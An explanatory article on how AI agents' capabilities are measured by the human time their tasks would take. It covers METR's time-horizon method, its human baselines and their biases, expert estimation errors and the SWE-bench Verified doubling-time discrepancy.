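# AI estimates of human task time as evidence of growing agent autonomy

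## What it means to give a task a human duration

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task over many steps, such as reading files, running commands, checking the results and revising its work. The tasks people give agents range from renaming a variable to writing an application, so the number of tasks completed is a poor guide to what agents can do. Developers and evaluators often instead measure a task by the time a person would need to do it. They tend to read a rise in that time as a sign that agents are becoming more autonomous.

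Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, reported that the share of individual users who sent OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. An AI model estimated the hours by reading the requests, and nobody timed people doing the tasks.

### Whose time

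Human-equivalent time is how long a person with stated skills and context would take to do a task without AI. An estimate that omits the skills and context is incomplete, because the same task can have more than one correct duration. For example, a maintainer who has looked after a software package for years might fix a bug in 20 minutes, while a newly hired contractor, who may be just as good a programmer, might need two hours.

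The example is close to a real case. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI agents can do, gave outside contractors some issues from one of its own code repositories. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that one issue, a flaw in a statistical resampling routine, took the maintainer 20 minutes and the contractor 113. Across the four issues with times for both, contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers.

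Most of that gap is context, which Kwa and colleagues define as information that experienced employees use to do a task but that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. In their example, also a bug fix, a maintainer remembers earlier bugs in the package and can guess at the cause, knows the code well enough to find the spot, and knows whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. The contractor has to work this out or do without it.

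The two people in the real case also produced fixes of different quality. METR's maintainers scored each fix as they would review a colleague's work. The maintainer's fix got 1.0, meaning it could be merged as it was, and the contractor's got 0.25, meaning someone had to change it first. So 113 minutes is the time the contractor took to produce a worse fix. Meeting the maintainer's standard would have taken the contractor longer, but nobody measured how much longer. A duration therefore needs to come with the standard the work had to meet, such as passing an automatic test or satisfying a reviewer who will have to maintain the code.

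A task's human duration also depends on the tools the person has. Someone working "without AI" still has an editor, documentation and a web browser, and a contractor without the browser would be slower still. The duration also depends on what counts as a single task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current definitions, restricts the word to coherent pieces of work that people could not trivially split up. By that rule, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. Twelve unrelated 20-minute bug fixes in one request would not make a four-hour task either, though a careless estimator could easily record them as one.

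### Where the durations come from

The most direct source of a human duration is a timed baseline, which measures how long people take to do the task. METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks, typically about four attempts per task, and keeps the times of those who succeed. For the bug fix, the baseline is two hours if METR times the contractor and 20 minutes if it times the maintainer.

An expert estimate comes from a knowledgeable person who has not been timed on the task. Evaluators use one when timing people is too expensive or when nobody they timed succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's current suite have durations estimated by experts.

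A model estimate is a duration that an AI model produces from a task description or a record of the work. It is cheap, and it is often the only practical choice for tasks from everyday use, since no company will pay people to redo by hand what its customers have asked an agent to do. In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Anthropic had its model Claude estimate human times for 100,000 conversations. Epoch AI, a research group, had three AI models do the same for 7,524 changes merged into the public Codex repository.

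These organisations have different people in mind. METR advises reading its two-hour tasks as taking two hours for someone with little or no prior context, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor. Anthropic tells Claude to assume a "competent professional" with all the relevant background. Epoch AI specifies one experienced engineer who already knows the codebase, works without AI tools and gets the change ready for review, and it tells the models not to count time spent learning the code. Johnston and colleagues ask how many minutes of hands-on work "an experienced human" would need, excluding waiting, approvals and builds. They do not say whether this person has seen the code before.

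The bug fix takes about two hours under METR's convention and about 20 minutes under Epoch AI's. Both answers are right under the wording that Johnston and colleagues used. An hour in a Codex figure may therefore not be equivalent to an hour in a METR figure, because the two may refer to different workers.

### Why the scale is logarithmic

METR's tasks take humans from about one second to more than 20 hours. On a linear axis covering that range, all the tasks under ten minutes would be crowded together at the left edge. A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal ratios, so 10 and 20 minutes are as far apart as 4 and 8 hours.

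The errors also grow in proportion to the task's length, so people misjudge a ten-minute task by minutes but a ten-hour task by hours. In an analysis of its own modelling choices, METR (2026) treated each recorded time as the task's true length multiplied by a random factor, and found that this described the data reasonably well. It estimated that 80% of single timings fall within about a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. So an expert estimate of one hour for the bug fix would be unremarkable whether the true length were 20 minutes or two hours.

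This is why evaluators average durations with the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers, which is equivalent to averaging their logarithms and converting back. Suppose three people take 20, 60 and 180 minutes. The geometric mean is 60 minutes, because one person was three times faster than the middle and one was three times slower, and the two cancel. The ordinary mean is 87 minutes, because the slowest time pulls it up. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because their timings were roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve) and because it better predicted the success of AI systems. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) put the increase from switching to the ordinary mean at about 25%.

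Averaging doesn't settle whose time to use, though. The geometric mean of the maintainer's 20 minutes and the contractor's two hours is 49 minutes, which matches neither person's time.

### The time horizon

Once each task has a duration, one can ask how an AI system's success rate falls as the durations grow. METR runs each system several times on every task, records success or failure, and fits a logistic curve. In the notation that Nguyen and Fithian use,

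$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = a - b\,\log_2(t), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the system succeeds, $t$ is the human-equivalent time of the task (in minutes, say), and $a$ and $b$ are two numbers fitted to that system's results. The value of $a$ fixes how well the system does on a one-minute task, where $\log_2(t)$ is zero. The value of $b$ is the amount by which the log-odds of success drop each time the human duration doubles.

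The time horizon is the human-equivalent time at which the curve passes through a stated probability. At 50% the odds are even and the logit is zero, which gives

$$t_{50} = 2^{a/b}$$

At 80% the odds are four to one and the logit is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, so

$$t_{80} = 2^{(a-1.39)/b} = t_{50}\cdot 2^{-1.39/b}$$

With $a = 4.14$ and $b = 0.6$, for instance, the 50% horizon is about 120 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 24 minutes. That fivefold gap is typical. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so a few surprising failures on very short tasks can flatten it, lowering the 80% horizon and raising the 50% one.

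The bug fix shows why the choice of worker matters. For the same agent and the same bug, the curve above predicts a 50% success rate using the contractor's two hours and about 83% using the maintainer's 20 minutes.

An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. In an example from METR, an agent running GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is an average over a particular collection of tasks, so a different collection would give a different horizon.

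Doubling time is the calendar time in which the time horizon of the best systems doubles. To estimate it, one plots the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. With only two systems the arithmetic is short: if their releases are $\Delta$ months apart and the horizon goes from $h_1$ to $h_2$,

$$\text{doubling time} = \frac{\Delta}{\log_2(h_2/h_1)}$$

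so a rise from 30 minutes to two hours over 14 months is two doublings, or one every seven months. Kwa and colleagues estimated 207 days for systems released between 2019 and 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates play no part in fitting the horizons themselves. The steady exponential growth is therefore something METR observed, and not something the method assumed.

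### What autonomy means here

Autonomy here means completing a task without intervention, where an intervention is a person correcting or redirecting the agent during the task. An agent that receives the bug report and returns an acceptable fix, with no further message from anyone, has worked autonomously. If the maintainer has to tell it that the bug is in a different file, the work no longer counts as autonomous, even if the final fix is just as good.

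A task's human duration is different from how long an agent runs. METR says that a time horizon is not the length of time that agents can act autonomously, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent might fix the two-hour bug in ten minutes, or spend three hours on it without making progress. Johnston and colleagues measured running time separately from human-equivalent time. They summed running time over agents working in parallel, and the heaviest users inside OpenAI reached about 71 hours of agent time in an average day. This total measures how much work a person has set agents to do, and it would be the same even if the agents needed constant correction.

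Autonomy is also different from authority to act. An agent's owner decides whether it may merge its own fix, deploy it to customers or spend money. Some owners are more cautious than others, so an agent that often needs help may have more of these permissions than one that never does. Human-equivalent time therefore doesn't indicate which permissions an agent has.

Some developers record duration and autonomy separately. The Decoder, a news site, described a report in which Anthropic had Claude rate transcripts on several measures, including the time a person would need without AI, the AI's level of autonomy, and whether the task succeeded. There would be little reason to collect all three if the time estimate were a good enough stand-in for autonomy and success.

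### The argument in five premises

To get from rising durations to growing autonomy, and from there to forecasts about work, one needs all of the following.

1. The assigned duration tracks how long people take. An estimator that puts the bug fix at two hours is wrong if the person in question is the maintainer. A constant error of this kind may do little harm to a trend, but an error that varies with the length of the task is more troublesome.

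2. Tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. Much of the contractor's two hours goes on getting to know unfamiliar code, and it is not obvious that this part is hard for a system that can read thousands of lines in seconds. On METR's own issues, Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse than the maintainers' times would predict and about as well as the contractors' times would. That supports the premise if one uses a newcomer's time, but it rests on a handful of issues and three AI systems from 2024.

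3. The agent completed the task, unaided. A request for the bug fix has the same human-equivalent time whether the agent solved it alone, solved it after four corrections, or gave up.

4. The trend does not come from changes in which tasks people delegate, or in the estimator. If a team that used to keep its hard bugs to itself starts sending them to an agent, the average duration of its requests goes up, and the agent need not have improved at all. The same happens if a newer estimating model puts the same fix at three hours where the old one put it at two.

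5. The trend can be projected, and task time converts into labour replaced. These are two claims, and the second again depends on whose time it is. In its work on coding agents, METR (2026) uses a "time savings factor", the estimated time without AI divided by the estimated time with it. If prompting the agent and checking its fix takes ten minutes, the factor is 2 measured against the maintainer and 12 measured against the contractor.

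The first four premises are enough to support the claim that agents are becoming more autonomous, but forecasts and estimates of labour substitution also need the fifth.

Which premises are most in doubt depends on where the tasks come from. On a benchmark, the agent works alone, an automatic scorer checks the result, and every system faces the same tasks, so premises 3 and 4 hold largely by design. It is less certain that the durations are right or that such tidy tasks resemble anyone's job. Delegated tasks, which users hand to an agent in real use, have the opposite strengths. They are real work by definition, but the estimated hours describe the work requested, whether or not the agent completes it. A user who asked Codex for a full day's work in May 2026 and got back something useless still counts towards the 25.6%.

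## Timing people on the tasks

The baseline times METR records depend on whom it pays to do the tasks, how it pays them and what it does when they fail.

### How METR gets a time

METR's current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks from three collections, and METR timed people differently in each.

| Collection | Tasks | Human time | Who did the tasks | What METR recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
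| HCAST | 157 | about 1 minute to 30 hours | outside contractors | time taken to reach a target score |
| RE-Bench | 5 | 8 hours | outside contractors | score reached in 8 hours |
| SWAA | 66 | about 1 to 30 seconds | METR's own staff | time taken to answer |

HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) covers nearly the whole range of task times between a minute and a day. One task that takes people about an hour is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and write a script that does it. Another, which takes eight hours, is to achieve a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies.

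To time HCAST tasks, METR uses contractors who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average. Kwa and colleagues report that most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They aren't a random sample of engineers. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that METR found them mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and that 140 people made the 563 attempts in the HCAST study, about four each.

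The contractor gets the same instructions, computing environment and tools as an AI agent. METR asks the contractor to work as quickly as possible and forbids AI assistance. It records the contractor's screen and audio, and staff review the recordings to catch cheating. A program then scores the result. Many tasks are pass-or-fail, and for the rest METR sets a target score for success, which is the same for people and agents.

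METR usually collects about four attempts, and the geometric mean of the successful ones becomes the task's human duration.

The other two collections, RE-Bench and SWAA, work differently. RE-Bench is a set of machine learning research problems on which contractors had eight hours to get the best score they could. METR set the pass mark for AI systems at the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. The eight hours is therefore a time limit, and nobody measured how long a person needs to reach the pass mark. The contractors could use AI tools, which may have raised the pass mark. SWAA consists of single-step questions, such as which of four files probably contains a password. METR's staff answered them in a purpose-built web application because the usual set-up adds a few seconds to tens of seconds, far too much for a two-second task.

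METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead, and long tasks are overrepresented in this group. The current suite (METR, 2026) has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but only five of them have timed baselines, down from six. Those five may well be the RE-Bench tasks, since there are exactly five of those. If so, METR has not recorded a finishing time of eight hours or more for any task in the suite.

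### What happens to the failures

METR discards unsuccessful attempts when it estimates how long tasks take people. Kwa and colleagues count 286 successes on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, out of 558 attempts according to the main text of their paper and about 460 according to its appendix. On either count, METR discarded more than a third of the attempts.

They did this partly because a few attempts per task are too few to show how the chance of success rises with time spent. They also thought many failures had little to do with the task. Some contractors lacked the right expertise, and others gave up for no clear reason, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. The pay scheme made this worse, since a contractor who was stuck could often earn more by guessing or quitting and starting another task.

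But some failed attempts are still evidence of how long a task takes. If a competent person works on a task all day without finishing, it can evidently take more than a day.

Suppose five people attempt a task. Three finish, after 2, 3 and 4.5 hours, and the other two give up at eight hours. METR's method takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is three hours. The alternative is to count each failure as a time longer than eight hours. Medical researchers use this method, called survival analysis, for patients who are still alive at the end of a trial.

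The simplest version uses the median. In order, the five times are 2, 3, 4.5, more than 8 and more than 8, so the middle one is 4.5 hours, whatever the last two would have been. One can go further by assuming that the times are log-normal, as METR's roughly are, and choosing the curve that makes the five results most likely. That means maximising

$$L(\mu,\sigma) = f(2)\,f(3)\,f(4.5)\,\bigl[1-F(8)\bigr]^2$$

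where $f$ is the log-normal density, $F(8)$ is the probability of finishing within eight hours, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the time. The maximum is at about $\mu = 1.71$ and $\sigma = 0.84$, which gives a median of $e^{1.71}$, or about 5.5 hours. That is nearly twice METR's figure, from the same five people.

If everyone succeeds, the two methods give about the same answer. But often fewer than half of the attempts at METR's longer tasks succeed, so dropping failures makes those tasks in particular look shorter than they are. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and have less confidence in their longer durations. In a later note on the method's limits, METR likewise says that survival analysis would give longer task times.

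The eight-hour limit can also hide very large differences between tasks. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives the example of two tasks, one taking anywhere from 1 to 10 hours and the other anywhere from 1 to 100, with every time in the range equally likely. Among people who finish within eight hours, the times for both tasks are spread evenly from one to eight hours, with a geometric mean of about four. But 78% of people finish the first task within the limit and 7% finish the second, and METR doesn't use these completion rates when it computes a task's duration.

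Survival analysis only partly solves the problem, because it assumes that the people who stopped would have finished eventually, and that their stopping was unrelated to how much work they had left. A contractor who quits out of boredom after 20 minutes barely distorts the estimate, since almost any plausible time for the task is longer than that. One who quits because they are stuck probably had much more work left than the method infers. Someone who knows no cryptography might never finish a cryptography task, in which case any finite estimate of their time would be wrong.

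Rein, one of Kwa's co-authors, said in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that including failures would be good but would take more attempts per task. With about four attempts per task, METR's choice to leave them out is defensible, but it means that the recorded time for a long task reflects only the people who finished it within the limit.

### Context, skill and pay

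Contractors take longer because they lack context, and the extra time can have little to do with a task's difficulty. One issue from METR's own code required adding simple comments to ten files. A maintainer did it in about five minutes, and a contractor took 93. HCAST tasks are self-contained, so the gap on them is probably smaller, but METR still thinks its durations likely overestimate the time an expert would need.

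Kwa and colleagues also watched recordings of 50 attempts to see how people spent their time. Over a quarter of it went to recalling relevant information, such as how to forward a network port, which someone who did this work every day might already know. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead lengthens short tasks proportionally much more than long ones. Five minutes of it would double the recorded time for five minutes of work, but add only about 2% to four hours of work.

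Kwa and colleagues think the contractors are much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make the recorded times too short for an average engineer. But the contractors are probably slower than engineers at a leading AI company, for whom the times would be too long.

METR also tries to match people to tasks that suit them, which can understate how much longer hard tasks take than easy ones. A strong engineer might need one hour for an easy task and four for a hard one, while a weaker engineer needs two and eight. The hard task takes either of them four times as long. But if METR gives the easy task to the weaker engineer and the hard task to the stronger one, it records two hours and four hours, a ratio of only two. Dropping failed attempts can have the same effect even without matching, because weaker people are less likely to succeed at the hard tasks, so fewer of their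 times count toward the average.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein for AXRP, raised a related worry. People who can multiply two-digit numbers by hand need a couple of minutes to do it, and people who can solve a simple differential equation may need about as long, although far fewer people can solve one. Rein replied that METR wants to take expertise out of the measure. AI systems already answer questions that only specialists can answer, yet they fail at jobs that need many steps and little expertise. METR hopes that the time qualified people take will come closer to measuring that weakness. On this view, using better-qualified people for specialist tasks is partly deliberate, but the recorded durations still come from different kinds of workers.

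Witkin's sharpest criticism is that the pay scheme rewarded slowness and so inflated the times. Contractors earned $50 to $100 an hour. Those who succeeded at a task also got a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average time people took on it, and the fastest person got a further bonus of the full hourly rate times that average. At $80 an hour and an average of four hours, the bonuses would be $160 for succeeding and another $320 for being fastest. Someone who expected to succeed but not to be fastest would earn $80 more for every extra hour.

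The pay scheme may have encouraged some dawdling, but people who dawdled had less time for the next task, which paid the same rate and offered a new bonus. Kwa and colleagues think the scheme mainly encouraged people to give up too soon. That would shorten the recorded times on long tasks, because the people who gave up drop out of the average. Determining which effect was larger would require timings of the same tasks under another pay scheme.

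Random error also matters, especially for the longest tasks. Tasks whose recorded times are too high are overrepresented among those with the longest recorded times. METR concludes that the times for most of its longest tasks are probably overestimates. Dropping failures has the opposite effect, so the overall direction of the error on long tasks is unclear. For short tasks, the overhead makes the recorded times too long.

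### A time horizon for people

METR knows which contractors succeeded and which failed, so it can fit the same kind of success curve to people as it fits to AI systems. Kwa and colleagues did this and found a 50% time horizon of about 1.5 hours for the contractors. An earlier version of the calculation gave about one hour. They had expected something nearer eight hours, because METR was willing to pay for up to eight hours on each task.

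Kwa and colleagues think the human figure is artificially low, because so many of the failures seemed to come from the way METR paid people. Taken at face value, the figure would mean that AI systems overtook skilled professionals some time ago, since OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, has a horizon of about 110 minutes in the same paper.

The fitted curve gives good reason to agree with them. In the earlier notation, where the log-odds of success are $a - b\log_2(t)$ with $t$ in minutes, the human values are about $a_h = 2.55$ and $b_h = 0.39$. These values imply that people fail 22% of ten-minute tasks, which is hard to believe of professionals with five years' experience and hours to spare. They also imply a 7% chance of success on a task of 167 hours, about a month's work. That seems too low, because software companies would not survive long if only one in 14 of their month-long projects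 succeeded.

One proposal is to use the human curve anyway, as a replacement for METR's fixed 50%. The argument is that 50% is an arbitrary pass mark. People also become less reliable as tasks get longer, so it seems odd to call an AI system less than human because it fails most month-long tasks when people might fail them too. One would instead look for the duration at which the AI system's success rate equals the human rate. Setting the two curves equal gives

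$$t^* = 2^{(a-a_h)/(b-b_h)}$$

GPT-5 has $a = 4.1$ and $b = 0.58$. On ten-minute tasks its curve gives a 90% success rate, compared with 78% for METR's contractors. On 16-hour tasks it gives 16%, compared with 21% for the contractors. GPT-5 is more reliable than the contractors on tasks shorter than about four and a half hours, where the curves cross (using unrounded values), and less reliable on longer ones. The crossing point is roughly twice GPT-5's 50% horizon.

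This method uses the failures that METR otherwise discards, and it addresses the common question of whether an AI system is as reliable as a person. But the answer depends heavily on the quality of the human data. The formula divides by the difference between the two slopes, which is close to zero for Claude Opus 4.5, so its crossing point is 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. If better-motivated people had succeeded on half of the 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22% in METR's fit, the same AI results would have given a crossing point of 36 minutes.

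Witkin cites the HCAST researchers' own observation that people at work mostly attempt tasks that they and their employers are confident they can do. An employer with a cryptography problem, for example, looks for a cryptographer. A contractor's failure rate on unfamiliar tasks is therefore a poor guide to how often the person who would normally do the job fails, and an AI system that beats the contractor may still be less reliable than that person.

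### Tasks of days and weeks

Paying people more and matching them better to the tasks would resolve much of this, and is affordable for tasks of an hour or two. The first suite took 2,529 hours of human work across more than 800 attempts. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors said that METR had spent over $150,000 on baselining.

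Costs rise quickly with length. Two baselines for each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take

$$2 \times 50 \times 32 = 3{,}200 \text{ hours}$$

which is more than the whole first suite needed, for only 100 attempts. At the rates Witkin reports, including bonuses, that would cost between $240,000 and $800,000. This assumes that everyone succeeds. If half of the attempts failed near the end, METR would need about 6,400 hours to get the same 100 times. For tasks of 167 hours, the same plan would take 16,700 hours even without failures, or about eight years of one person's full-time work.

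Rein said that longer tasks need people with more specialised expertise, who charge more, and that people fail at them more often. Their completion times are also harder to interpret. A contractor can do a two-hour task in one sitting, but someone working on a problem for a month will sleep on it, think about it on the train and ask colleagues for advice, and it isn't obvious how much of this should count as time spent on the task. METR also says in its note on limitations that most months-long tasks involve collaboration, whereas the tasks in its suite are self-contained. A project that takes five people a month might take one person five months, or much longer if no single person has all the skills.

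Timing people on long tasks also takes a long time, and AI systems keep improving in the meantime. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its results, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite.

### What a timed baseline can check

A timed baseline measures how long someone took to complete a task to a known standard. Estimates don't rest on such a measurement, so it is natural to test them against baselines. But a baseline built on a few attempts is itself imprecise.

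METR's analysis of noise puts the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of a single timing at 0.78, and averaging $n$ successes divides this by $\sqrt{n}$. This means that 80% of single timings fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length. The factor shrinks to 2.0 for the average of two successes and to 1.6 for four. Even estimates that matched every true length exactly would differ from a four-success baseline by more than a factor of 1.6 on one task in five. Smaller differences on single tasks are therefore weak evidence that an estimator is wrong.

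Testing an estimator on many tasks averages out only some of this noise. The calculation treats every timing as independent, but Witkin objects that the same people did several tasks. A slow contractor who did four tasks may have lengthened the recorded times for all four.

The estimate also has to be for the same kind of worker as the person timed. Epoch AI's models estimate the time for an engineer who already knows the code, so even a correct estimate would look badly wrong against a contractor's time. Comparing ratios between tasks helps a little, because a constant gap between maintainers and contractors would cancel out, but on METR's issues the gap ranged from about 5 to 18 times.

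Timed baselines are most useful for checking estimates of tasks that take between about 15 minutes and a few hours, because people often succeed at these tasks and the overhead is a modest share of the total time. They can show whether an estimator puts tasks in roughly the right order and whether it is wrong by a factor of five. METR's suite has at most five timed tasks of eight hours or more, so there is almost nothing to test a 20-hour estimate against.

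## Asking experts how long a task would take

METR uses estimated durations for 29% of the tasks in its current suite, up from 12% (21 of 169) in its first. Many of the tasks with estimated durations are long, and long tasks best distinguish the newest AI systems.

### How evaluators collect estimates

An estimate can be a single number, such as six hours. METR's researchers produced numbers like this for the 21 tasks. According to Kwa and colleagues, they drew on how long people had taken on similar tasks and on times from quality-assurance (QA) runs, in which someone works through a task to check that it works. People had completed every task in the first suite at least once, so an estimate could start from a real completion even where METR had no usable baseline. However, many of these people were METR's own staff or worked under different rules from the contractors.

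For some tasks, METR uses the QA time as the duration. This is risky because testers and contractors do different jobs. A tester who stops to report a broken file will take longer than a contractor would, and one who helped write the task already knows how to solve it. An evaluator could scale the QA time to correct for this. If contractors usually take twice as long as testers, a three-hour QA run becomes a six-hour estimate. But that ratio can only come from tasks that contractors finished, which are mostly shorter, and it may not hold for a task that takes days.

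Estimators can also choose from a few time bands. The best-known example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug fixes and small features from open-source Python projects. Professional developers judged whether each task would take under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or over four hours, and OpenAI published these estimates when it released the set in 2024.

A time band is easier to choose than a number, but an evaluator who wants a time horizon has to convert the band into a number. The natural choice for "one to four hours" is the geometric mean of the two ends, which is two hours. If the task takes one hour, that estimate is too high by a factor of two, even though the developer chose the right band. The outer bands are worse because they are open-ended, so "under 15 minutes" could mean three minutes or 12.

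An estimate also depends on whether the estimator has seen the solution. OpenAI's annotators could see the accepted fix. This made them less likely to miss a hidden difficulty, but a one-line fix can look like five minutes' work even when finding the line took all afternoon. Kelley and Jacoby's *Adult Egocentrism* (1996) found a similar effect with anagrams. People who could see the answers were worse at judging which anagrams others would find hard than people who had solved them first. This suggests that a QA tester who has just done a task can estimate its length better than someone who has only read the solution.

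### How people misjudge durations

The best-known error in estimating time is the planning fallacy, which Kahneman and Tversky named in *Intuitive Prediction* (1979). People expect their own projects to go roughly to plan, even when they know similar projects overran. Kahneman and Tversky argue that planners think through the steps of the project at hand and neglect how long similar projects took.

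In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average the students forecast 34 days and took 56. Only about 30% finished by the date they had forecast. The students also estimated how long they would need if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and their average answer, 49 days, was still shorter than the actual average.

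Buehler and colleagues found that people underestimated their own completion times but not other people's. METR's experts estimate how long somebody else would take, so this finding is not a reason to think their estimates are too short.

In *The Curse of Expertise* (1999), Hinds asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long novices would take on tasks such as using a mobile phone. Experts underestimated the novices' times, and people with moderate experience predicted them more accurately. METR's durations are meant to describe someone with little prior context, so an engineer who knows the code well may be the wrong person to estimate them.

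The direction of the error also depends on how long the task is. Vierordt reported in *Der Zeitsinn nach Versuchen* (1868) that when people try to reproduce time intervals, they make short ones too long and long ones too short. His intervals lasted seconds, and perceiving a few seconds is very different from predicting a day's work. But Roy and Christenfeld reported in *Effect of Task Length on Remembered and Predicted Duration* (2008) that people also overestimated short tasks and underestimated longer ones, both when they predicted the duration and when they remembered it.

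This pattern is called compression, and an estimator doesn't have to be careless to produce it. Someone who is unsure about a task can sensibly move the estimate towards the length of a typical task. Suppose the typical task takes an hour, and the estimator moves each guess 30% of the way towards it on a logarithmic scale. A task of length $t$ hours then gets an estimate of

$$\hat t = 1^{0.3} \cdot t^{0.7} = t^{0.7}$$

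A 15-minute task is estimated at about 23 minutes and a 16-hour task at about seven hours. The estimates keep the tasks in the right order but shrink a 64-fold range to about 18-fold.

Compression makes estimates for tasks that really take 16 hours too short on average. METR believes the recorded times of most of its longest tasks are too long, which can also be true because some tasks labelled 16 hours will be shorter tasks that somebody badly overestimated. Whether these overestimates outweigh the compression depends on how noisy the estimates are and how strong the compression is.

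### Estimates of software work

Software companies have estimated how long their work would take for decades, and researchers have compared many of these estimates with the actual times. Moløkken and Jørgensen found in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (2003) that 60% to 80% of projects overran their budgeted effort or their schedule. The average overrun in effort was 30% to 40%.

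An error of that size would hardly matter for a time horizon, but project records probably overstate how accurate estimators are. A project consists of many tasks, so some of the errors cancel, and a team running late can drop a feature to stay near the estimate. Neither applies to an evaluator who estimates a single task with a fixed pass mark.

Single-task estimates are much noisier. In *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-Based Estimates of Software Development Effort* (2007), Grimstad and Jørgensen had seven software professionals estimate 60 tasks over three months. Six of the tasks came up twice, and the same person's two estimates of a task differed by 71% on average. Anthropic compared Claude's estimates with developers' estimates from the project tracker JIRA, which probably contain this kind of noise too.

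Estimators are also easy to influence. In *The Impact of Customer Expectation on Software Development Effort Estimates* (2004), Jørgensen and Sjøberg told some estimators how much effort the customer expected the work to take. Their estimates moved towards that figure even when they knew it didn't indicate the real effort. A QA time could have the same effect. An expert who would otherwise have said ten hours may say four after learning that a tester took three.

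The noise in METR's own estimates, a factor of four against three for single timings, is much larger than the overruns in the project surveys. If experts' errors were independent, averaging two estimates would give about the same precision as one timing, since

$$\frac{\ln 4}{\sqrt 2} \approx 0.98 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln 3 \approx 1.10$$

Asking more experts is much faster than timing a long task, since two estimates take minutes and a timing takes days. But experts who have read the same task description and QA notes are likely to make some of the same mistakes, and averaging their estimates doesn't remove those.

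### The SWE-bench Verified discrepancy

Using estimated task durations can change the measured trend. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to published results on SWE-bench Verified, using the annotators' estimated time bands, they found a doubling time of about 70 days. Their headline figure, from METR's mostly timed tasks, was about seven months.

Much of that difference comes from the different periods covered. The headline figure covers 2019 to 2025, whereas the SWE-bench trend runs from late 2023 through 2024. When only systems from 2024 are included, the doubling time on METR's own tasks is 143 days, which reduces the gap from a factor of three to a factor of two.

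Only an annotation error that changes with the length of the task is likely to produce a gap this large. Random mistakes probably aren't the reason. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with uncertainty in the human times, including the estimated ones, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. A constant error wouldn't explain the gap either, because if annotators put every task at half its true length, every horizon would halve and the growth rate would stay the same.

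Kwa and colleagues found such an error when they compared the annotators' estimates with their contractors' times. The annotators had underestimated the times most on the easiest tasks. This makes weaker AI systems, which can only do the easy tasks, look worse than they would if measured by the contractors' times, so later improvement looks steeper.

To see how large the error would have to be, suppose a contractor takes 30 minutes on a task that annotators put at eight, and two hours on a task that annotators also put at two hours. An AI system's horizon moves from the first task to the second. Measured in contractors' time, it has grown fourfold, which is two doublings. Measured in annotators' time, it has grown 15-fold, which is 3.9 doublings. Over the same period, a doubling time of 143 days in contractors' time would become

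$$143 \times \frac{2}{3.9} \approx 73 \text{ days}$$

in annotators' time, which is almost exactly what Kwa and colleagues found. These durations are invented, but METR's internal issues suggest that a distortion of this size is plausible. One of them, an error about a missing file, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The resampling bug took 20 and 113. The maintainer's time rises fourfold from the first issue to the second, while the contractor's rises only 1.4-fold. (The contractor's second fix was the worse one, so the real rise is somewhat larger.)

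But OpenAI asked the annotators to imagine an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, and METR's contractors hadn't. The time contractors spend learning the code, like the time they spend reading instructions, adds proportionally more to short tasks. So even if the annotators were exactly right about the engineer they were asked to imagine, their estimates would still have given a much shorter doubling time than the contractors' times. The pattern is also the opposite of compression, which makes short tasks look too long and would lengthen the doubling time.

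The tasks themselves may also explain part of the gap. SWE-bench issues and their fixes are public, so AI systems may have seen some of the answers in training. AI developers also advertise their scores on the benchmark, which gives them a reason to improve at this kind of task in particular. Either could cause AI systems to improve faster on SWE-bench than on METR's tasks, most of which METR keeps private.

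The range of durations is also narrow. Only 45 of the 500 tasks are in the bands above one hour, so the result depends heavily on the duration assigned to "under 15 minutes". Suppose a system's horizon rises over a year from the middle of that band to 30 minutes. The doubling time is 126 days if the middle is taken to be four minutes, and 191 days if it is taken to be eight.

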